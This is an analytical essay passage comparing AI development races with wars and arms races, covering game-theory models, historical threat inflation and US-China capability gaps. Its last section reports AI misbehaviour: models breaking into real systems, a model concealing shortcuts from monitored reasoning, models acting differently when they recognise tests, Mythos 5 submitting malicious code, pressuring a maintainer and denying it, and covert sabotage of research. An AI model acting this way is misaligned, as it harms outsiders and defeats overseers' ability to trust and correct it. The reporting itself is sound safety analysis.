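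Suppose A has a 70% chance of beating B today, but B is growing, and by next year A's chance will be 30%. Both sides know this, so their estimates of their own chances add up to 1. Each would again lose 0.1 by fighting. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.6 of the territory for good. If it waits, B will be able to push it down to 0.2, because A could then get no more than that by fighting. B can offer A the whole territory for this year, but if this year makes up a tenth of the territory's total value, waiting is worth only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to A. B would promise to be generous later, but A can't enforce the promise, so it attacks, even though neither side is overconfident.

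Powell thinks large, rapid shifts in power explain preventive wars, attacks by states that gain from striking first, and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger. He also questions whether better information would have prevented the Second World War. Britain spent the 1930s unsure how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

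So starting a war is only moderate evidence that a leader was overconfident. He may have accurately judged that waiting would be worse, as some attackers in preventive wars perhaps did. Or, like Japan's leaders, he may have judged his chances well while his enemy misjudged its own.

### Without an army to fight

A company that wants to build more capable AI needs chips, electricity and researchers. It doesn't need to defeat anyone who is trying to stop it or wait for negotiations with its rivals to fail. It will enter the race if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, is greater than the cost of taking part.

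Entering a race makes sense if the expected winnings exceed the cost of entry, which is a much easier condition to meet than the one for war. Suppose five companies each put their chance of coming first at 20%, the prize is worth 100, and entering costs 10. Each expects to win 20 on average, so all five enter, though four will lose. Their estimates add up to exactly 100%, and none of them had to exaggerate its chances against its rivals to justify entering. A company might enter even with a 12% chance, since its expected winnings of 12 would still exceed the cost.

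Joining the race is slightly better evidence about the advantage claim, because a developer that joins with a small chance of winning must think the prize is large. This evidence is still weak, since coming second may also bring a large reward.

A race, like a war, may involve a failure to reach a settlement, but that failure doesn't require anyone to be optimistic. If haste is dangerous, all the developers might do better by agreeing to go slower, just as Fearon's states would do better by agreeing not to fight. But each developer would need assurance that the others weren't secretly speeding up. Without it, they face a commitment problem like the one Powell describes.

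### One willing developer is enough to start

Since a developer can start alone, the decision to start may fall to whoever is most hopeful. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. They must decide whether to publish, which could help people prepare defences but could also help someone build a weapon. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, which makes it public despite the others' objections.

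Something similar happened in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish results suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt at secrecy failed.

The curse is a form of selection, so it doesn't require anyone to be biased. Suppose several developers each estimate the value of starting a race, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero. The table gives the most hopeful developer's average error, in standard deviations, and the chance that at least one developer thinks starting is worthwhile when its true value is one standard deviation below zero.

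| Developers | Average error of the most hopeful | Chance that at least one starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

This matters most for the claim about keeping control. If the true chance of keeping control is 70%, and developers' estimates typically miss by 10 percentage points, the most hopeful of five developers will estimate it at about 82% on average, and the most hopeful of ten at about 85%.

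A careful developer could correct for this as Alice does with her dice. Before starting, it should ask why others with equally good evidence have held back, and lower its estimate accordingly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give some weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own.

The figures in the table assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar tests. Shared evidence makes their estimates more alike, so the most hopeful one is less extreme. If three quarters of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the most hopeful of five estimates is on average only 0.58 standard deviations too high, half the figure for independent errors. The common error remains, however. If a popular safety test misses some kind of misaligned system, every developer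 that relies on it will make the same mistake, and comparing their estimates won't reveal it. A common error could also be too pessimistic. The curse accounts only for optimism that comes from differences between developers, so an optimistic common error would need another cause, such as wishful judgement.

The curse also applies more to the developer that starts a race than to those that join later. The first developer chooses whether there is a race at all. Once the race has begun, a second developer must either compete or let the first continue unopposed, so it can reasonably join even if it wishes nobody had started.

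### Racing with accurate beliefs

Competition can keep a race going even if every participant knows exactly how dangerous it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built a model to explain why firms might keep racing even when they would slow down if their rivals did, as two lab leaders have said they would.

Two firms develop the same technology. Each improves its version at a steady pace until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing the technology, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from what they have built. In the basic version of the model, both firms know the disaster rate and see immediately when the other stops.

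If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing for another moment raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but also exposes all of them to disaster. The firm should continue as long as the percentage growth rate of its profits exceeds the disaster rate. For example, if another year of development would raise profits by 10%, the firm continues when that year carries a 4% risk of disaster and stops once the risk has climbed to 10%.

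The race can go further while both firms are still active. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never passes the point at which an imaginary firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm expects to pull ahead, so it overrates what it will gain by continuing. Beyond that point, even a firm with a stationary rival would rather stop. A real firm that stops there can count on the other to notice and stop as well, so neither has a reason to go on.

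The firms stop at a level of danger that depends on how much they gain by being ahead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms share a growing prize. With the settings used in the paper's graphs, they stop when the cumulative chance of disaster is about 22% if each always gets half. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, there is an equilibrium in which both continue until the chance is about 78%. These settings are illustrative and aren't estimates for AI. The firms have the same accurate beliefs about the danger in both cases, but in the second, an observer who saw only their conduct could not tell them from the over-optimistic firm.

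The results get worse when firms can't see or trust each other. If a firm takes long enough to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, because the first to stop would fall behind with little hope that the other would follow soon. In another example, the delay has to be very long for this to happen, averaging more than 15 units of time when a continuing race would typically end in disaster after one.

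Distrust is a bigger problem. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is of a kind that never stops, whatever happens, stopping looks pointless. Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium, rational firms then race until disaster strikes, with probability one. On their illustrative settings, with news of a stop taking two units of time on average to arrive, a firm has to be at least 91% sure that its rival is of this kind. That threshold is extreme, but under the same formulas it falls to about 62% if the disaster rate is 40% lower, because a firm has more to lose by stopping alone when the race is less dangerous.

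In this case, firms race to disaster because they distrust their rivals. If that distrust is mistaken, their error is too much pessimism about others, and reducing their confidence in themselves would not correct it.

Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which the danger remains after everyone has stopped racing. A firm that already faces a high risk then has less of a future to lose, so a little more risk matters less to it, and greater danger can make it race for longer. Outsiders might infer from this that the firm thinks the technology is safe, when it actually thinks the technology is dangerous.

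In the model, developers race towards a likely disaster even though everyone knows the disaster rate, so racing is not by itself proof that a developer has misjudged the odds. Real developers disagree a great deal about that rate, however, and the model does not show that their beliefs are accurate.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies in a simple race with known risks. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more units of money that round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

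The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players saw their current risk in every round.

The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, which were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

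The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The evidence that players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). In a simpler analysis that combined all situations, the players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

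Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the lagging players' choices to a fear of falling behind, but the payoffs could also explain them. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was too far behind to win could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 units more each time. In a real AI race, a disaster caused by a company in second place could hurt that company too.

Even players who were level had good reasons to take some risk, without having to feel lucky. Over nine rounds, the average length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize unless the risk caused them to lose everything. At the highest risk level, the chance of that was 10%, so the player's expected earnings would be about 99 units.

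A player's overall rate of Unsafe play is also weak evidence of how it makes decisions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and found that models with similar rates of Unsafe play sometimes responded quite differently to their rivals and to their position in the race.

### What entry alone reveals

A developer's entry into a race is stronger evidence of overconfidence when fewer well-calibrated developers would also enter. Suppose that half of all potential developers are overconfident about control, and that 90% of those would enter. If 80% of the well-calibrated developers would enter too, about 53% of entrants are overconfident, barely more than the initial 50%. If only 20% of the well-calibrated developers would enter, the figure is 82%. These numbers are invented, but Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a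 competitive industry is closer to the first case.

Starting a race that nobody else was running is closer to starting a war. A developer that cares about the result for everyone, and thinks losing control would be four times as bad as success would be good, should start one only if it puts the chance of keeping control above 80%. A developer that joins later may need much less confidence. It might join because it believes it has a 30% chance of keeping control and its rival has a 20% chance. Joining would then show that it thinks it is more careful than its rival, not that it thinks the race is safe. It could still be overconfident in thinking itself more careful.

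We could learn far more about a developer's beliefs from its conduct if its rivals had visibly stopped. The developer could no longer say that someone else would build the technology anyway. If it carried on alone, it would have to think either that the danger was low or that the gains were worth the risk.

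## Do racers underrate their rivals, as war-starters do, or overrate them?

A leader who is overconfident about a war has usually underrated the enemy, as Germany underrated the Soviet army in 1941. In two of the best-known technology races of the last century, Americans instead overrated their rivals. They hurried because they thought a rival was level or ahead, when it was far behind or hardly trying.

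Selection may explain the contrast. Governments that underrate an enemy are more likely to attack it, but selection may work the other way in a technology race. A crash programme to build a new weapon is expensive and often dangerous, and a government that thinks its rival is years behind has little reason to start one. The governments that do start one should therefore tend to be those that overrated the rival. A government can also make both errors about the same enemy. In 2003 the Bush administration overrated Iraq's weapons programmes and underrated the difficulty of running the country after the invasion.

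### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who later built the American bomb had fled Hitler's Europe. They expected Germany to build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

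That same month, Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, which the Germans still hadn't managed when they surrendered in May 1945.

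The fear was false, but that doesn't mean the physicists were badly calibrated. Compton's warning began with an "if", and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that a 10% chance of it could justify a rush to build it first. The Bulletin article treats the race as a mistake, but it grants that the scientists were right to rush given what they knew in 1942.

Continuing the project once they knew more is harder to defend. By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown Allied investigators that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had signed a 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about German research, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu,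 Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*).

### The missile gap

In 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within about three years, and perhaps as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". If the estimates were right, a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed most of America's bombers on the ground.

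By 1961 the United States had about forty such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at the RAND research institute. A declassified estimate from that September allowed for 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than several hundred. The Americans kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

This looks more like bad judgement than the German case does, because better estimates were available. The US Army and Navy disagreed with the high figures, but the Bulletin article reports that officials sidelined them. The Air Force also stood to gain from a high estimate, since it would operate most of the missiles built in response. Political scientists call this threat inflation, which means exaggerating a foreign danger, whether deliberately or because the exaggeration is convenient. Rendall and colleagues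 say it has often come from groups with both privileged information and something to gain from competition.

Khrushchev's boast also shows that concealment can have a different effect in a technology race than before a war. A government that bluffs successfully before a war may deter the attack, leaving no war for historians to count, whereas Khrushchev's bluff about missiles led his rival to build more of them.

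In both cases the Americans were wrong mainly about what the rival had chosen to do. Germany had excellent physicists, and the Soviet Union could have built far more missiles than it did.

### When the fear was right, or too weak

People who write about mistaken races choose their cases for the mistake, so the table also includes cases in which a government judged its rival correctly or underrated it.

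| Rival's programme | What the other side believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942 | Might be ready in 1943 | No crash programme |
| Soviet missiles, 1958 | Several hundred by about 1961 | Four in 1961 |
| American germ weapons, 1970s | Continuing in secret | The US had given them up in 1969 |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Most likely in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 |
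| Soviet satellite, 1957 | No need to hurry | In orbit four months before the first American one |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Soviet scientists probably at work on one | They were, and tested an early version in 1953 |

We can't tell from six famous cases how often such fears are exaggerated, and a few more cases could easily change the balance. But the errors in these six went in both directions. The American mistakes of 1949 and 1957 resemble overconfidence before a war, because both times the government thought it was comfortably ahead and underrated its rival. The 1957 mistake may also have contributed to the exaggerated missile estimates. Those estimates peaked within a year of the satellite launch, and analysts embarrassed at having underrated Soviet engineers had reason to overcorrect.

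Overrating a rival can be as dangerous as underrating one. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty banning germ weapons, but it assumed the Americans would cheat and built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of the programme's laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of Soviet citizens.

### Is China racing?

American officials describe China as both close and determined. Seth (2026) reported in June, in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, that Treasury Secretary Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks have also worried publicly about China eroding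 the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares the fear but draws a different conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because agents built by OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects that got ahead would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

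Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but objects that this step is mostly assertion. Different countries may lead in model scores, cyber defence, robotics and factories. A country with a better model still needs minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains to produce drones. He wants to know which capability China would be ahead in, by how much and for how long.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements and behavior obviously suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some of these actors believe the story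 and others are exaggerating the threat, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Self-interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese researcher Xiao Qian responded to Amodei's essay by pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Amodei does ask Washington to keep powerful chips from China, which would help Anthropic. But he also asks for limits on Anthropic's own pace, which would be odd if he were exaggerating a threat for profit. China's government has interests too. Its commerce ministry called the essay proof that America wants "technological hegemony", and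 the government would presumably deny racing whether or not it was.

The sceptics' case is weakest where it relies on public evidence. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret before 1990, and a secret Chinese programme might also leave few public signs. Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Officials mostly point to how good Chinese models are, while Rendall and colleagues mostly discuss what the Chinese government wants. China could have excellent models without planning to race to superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union had excellent rockets but only four intercontinental missiles.

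### What anyone can measure

In 1958, Americans had no good way to count Soviet missiles. A Chinese AI model is far easier to judge, because its developer usually sells access to it. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The programmer Simon Willison tried it that day and reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis, had given it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

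Twelve days later, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another Artificial Analysis index to measure the lag in days. He counted back from the release of a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days, but it would be 52 if counted from the day the model went on sale.

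By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The gap in points also grew, because American companies kept releasing models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, compared with 3 in October. Someone could therefore argue that China was level by quoting the October figure, or that America was pulling away by quoting the December one.

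Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably make open-weight models look closer than they are.

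These figures all compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They still give some indication of how far behind China is, because the leading open model is Chinese. On Raschka's index, the best Chinese model that anyone can use was at most 93 days behind in early December, and a closed Chinese model could have been less far behind.

The size of America's lead also depends on what you measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its roughly nine-to-one advantage in computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. He adds that the research lead could disappear overnight if someone stole or copied American models.

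Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Testing a model also can't show what its developer will build next, how carefully the developer handles its own systems, or what its government intends. The Bulletin article cites the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. Faking is hard when customers can try the model, so a boast about an unreleased model deserves more suspicion. Moonshot published its best model, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to build a secret lead, but little evidence about anyone else in China.

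### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

If exaggerated fear causes needless races, accurate information should help. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this is only sometimes true.

In the model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each starts with strength x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. Better performance makes a state more likely to win, and the winner then uses the technology. The technology works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins both states. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) measures enmity, or how much the state minds losing.

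The calculations are simplest when the better performer always wins. If each state knows only its own strength, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. If both strengths are public, the stronger state chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them divided by η, again up to 1. The table applies these formulas to a stronger state with a strength of 1 and an enmity of 0.9.

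| Rival's strength | Chance of disaster if strengths are secret | Chance of disaster if strengths are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 100% |

A state that learns its rival is weak can be careful and still win. If it learns that the rival is its equal, any caution would let the rival win, so both states give up all safety. When secrecy hides the rival's strength, the state chooses a level of care between these two, because it has to allow for a rival of any strength.

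In real races luck also matters, and a slightly better performer often loses, so cutting safety improves a racer's chances less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making both racers' strengths public then usually lowers the average risk. It raises the risk only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. They think early atomic research was far from being such a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether a little more effort would bring victory, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results.

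By the same formulas, if the true gap is 0.9 but the stronger state believes that its rival is its equal, it will choose no safety at all when it could have been completely safe. Hatred of losing, or enmity, has a similar effect even when everyone judges the gap correctly. With a gap of 0.3, the stronger state is completely safe if enmity is 0.3, but faces a 67% chance of disaster if enmity is 0.9. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled away is close to the maximum enmity of 1.

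For the United States and China, the effect of better information therefore depends on which measurements leaders believe. Public scores put the two countries a few months apart, which is the dangerous case in this model if a few months would settle the race. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio indicates a wide gap, which would let the leader be cautious. The model can't be used to determine which measure is right, and it assumes that both states know how safety trades off against speed, which no AI developer knows with any precision.

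### "We will beat them"

The war record is relevant to this claim because the claim is about one's own chances against a rival. Concealment is a smaller problem in the AI race than before a war, at least for today's models. When Trump said that America was leading by a lot, fact-checkers could compare his statement with public evidence within days. No one could check Germany's estimate of the Soviet army that way until the fighting had started.

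A forecast of who will be ahead in three years is much harder to check, because it depends on unreleased models, future chips and the rival's plans. The comparison with war therefore applies better here. The closest precedent is probably the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but expected it about four years later than the actual test in 1949. That kind of error is a reason to trust an official's 90% confidence in staying ahead somewhat less, though the discount should be smaller if the forecast rests on something countable, such as computing power.

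### "We must race because they are close"

The record of exaggerated threats is more relevant to this claim than the war record. It suggests that the speaker may have overrated China and that the claim should be discounted, especially the part about what China intends. The war record, a poor guide here, would suggest that the speaker has underrated China, which would strengthen the case for racing.

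Such a discount can change the decision. Suppose that losing to a sprinting rival would cost 100, that racing would halve the chance of losing, and that racing would add 20 in expected harm from accidents whether or not the rival was sprinting. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is sprinting is above 40%. An official who puts it at 60% will race. If people with similar fears have been right half as often as they expected, 30% would be a better estimate, and the official should hold back. (All of these figures are invented.)

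The calculation also treats the rival's plans as fixed. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. An American sprint based on an exaggerated estimate could make the estimate true, and the officials who made it would seem to have been right.

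## Is a misaligned AI system an opponent, a hazard, or both?

A developer that judges every rival correctly can still lose control of its own AI system. Past wars are more useful for understanding that risk if the system acts like an opponent. An enemy army studies its attacker, hides its strength and changes its plans. A badly built bridge does none of this, so an engineer who trusts it too much is making a different mistake from Germany's when it underestimated the Soviet army.

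AI systems can resemble either one. Three kinds of failure matter for the control claim:

- An accident is an error with no aim behind it, such as a system that misreads an instruction or runs with the wrong network settings.
- Gaming is the exploitation of a flawed measure of success. For example, a system that earns rewards for passing software tests may find a way to pass them without writing software that works.
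- Deception is deliberate. The system creates a false impression because this helps it reach a result that people would otherwise prevent.

"Deliberate" doesn't imply consciousness here. Rendall and colleagues point out that training can produce complex strategic behaviour whether or not the system experiences anything. One incident can involve more than one kind of failure, but it is still useful to separate them. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science blog that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead.

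### A fault doesn't hide

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures after helping to investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles.

If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been roughly one in a million. Using the engineers' estimate, it was about 39%. The actual loss rate, about 1 in 68, was some 1,500 times the managers' estimate. Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA later estimated the risk on those flights at about 1 in 10.

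The shuttle's managers were overconfident even though no enemy was misleading them. Challenger broke up after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had already found heat damage to these seals on boosters from earlier flights, and in one case the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because a seal had to burn three times as deep before it failed. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected the seals to burn at all.

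That reasoning looks like wishful judgement, and it was easier to keep up because errors were slow to be corrected. The shuttle programme's first 24 flights all returned safely before Challenger was lost on the twenty-fifth. But if the true risk is 1 in 100 per flight, 24 flights in a row will all be safe 79% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the managers' and the engineers' figures equally likely should have given the managers' figure only a 56% chance of being right after those flights. Selection may also have contributed, because an agency that chooses among designs will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated.

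The Shuttle managers were overconfident without facing an enemy, as were the doctors who overrated their own clinical trials. But the Shuttle case doesn't involve concealment. A fault may be hard to find, but a seal doesn't burn less when an inspection is due, so engineers can rely on repeated checks. If each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of catching a fault, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time.

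Some AI failures are of this kind, at least in part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which staff identified in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

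The January case took seven months to find, so correction was slow. But the transcript was available the whole time, and a wider search found it again. Engineering is therefore a better comparison than war for accidents. A developer's claim that its systems will almost never malfunction still warrants skepticism, and the Shuttle suggests that it may warrant a lot. The amount should be based on the record of safety estimates, because the record of wars includes mistakes that an enemy worked to cause.

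### When the score improves and the behaviour doesn't

Gaming is harder to place, because the system isn't hiding from anyone but the developer's evidence is wrong in a systematic way.

Part of the problem is that developers compare many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best, which also favours versions whose scores are too high by chance. If true quality and measurement error vary independently and by the same amount across ten versions, the one with the top score will, on average, seem about 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, but half of that lead will be measurement error. Gaming makes this worse, because a system in training can find and exploit errors in the measure that would otherwise have mattered little.

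Google published an example in October 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the run. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

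At the start, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them, every 100 would have become 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought the problem more than half solved.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. The run was small and not part of a production model, so it doesn't show how often Google's released models take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

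These results can be explained without assuming that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Training penalized the model for mentioning shortcuts, and it mentioned them less often. For the developer, the effect is still much like concealment, except that the developer's own training produced it.

War offers a parallel within the attacker's own army. American commanders in Vietnam judged progress partly by counting enemy dead, and most of the generals who answered a later survey said their own side had often inflated the counts. Leaders in Washington received plenty of feedback, but it was bad. When an AI system games its measures, correction is slow for the same reason. The developer gets evidence early and often, but the evidence is misleading. Wishful judgement adds to the problem because people seldom investigate a figure that has improved as they hoped. For these reasons, the comparison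 with war applies to the control claim about as well as to the rival claim, even if no AI system ever sets out to deceive its developers.

### Systems that recognise tests

Leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. As evidence, Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's testing and risks, and an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

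Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models to consult a written rule against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. In the model o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that the models took fewer covert actions when it was higher. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, but the experiment could not establish how much.

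A model can recognise a test without deceiving the tester. It may behave well only because the test looks like the examples on which developers trained it to behave well. Whether or not the model is deceptive, the developers' evidence is less informative than it seems.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted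 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. When another user flagged the code, the model denied wrongdoing. No real-world harm resulted.

AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed on whether the model thought everyone involved was simulated, which would be the natural excuse for its behavior. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model judged in its written reasoning that the website was probably real, but still treated the developers on it as part of the exercise.

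AISI then replayed the situation in simulated copies. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

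A mistaken belief about being in a test therefore doesn't explain the attacks well. The replays also don't show the model acting as an enemy of its developers. Mythos 5 misled outsiders while pursuing a task its testers had given it, which looks like both gaming and deception. Deceiving the developers would be more serious for the control claim, and there is some evidence of that too. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes transcripts in which models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment.

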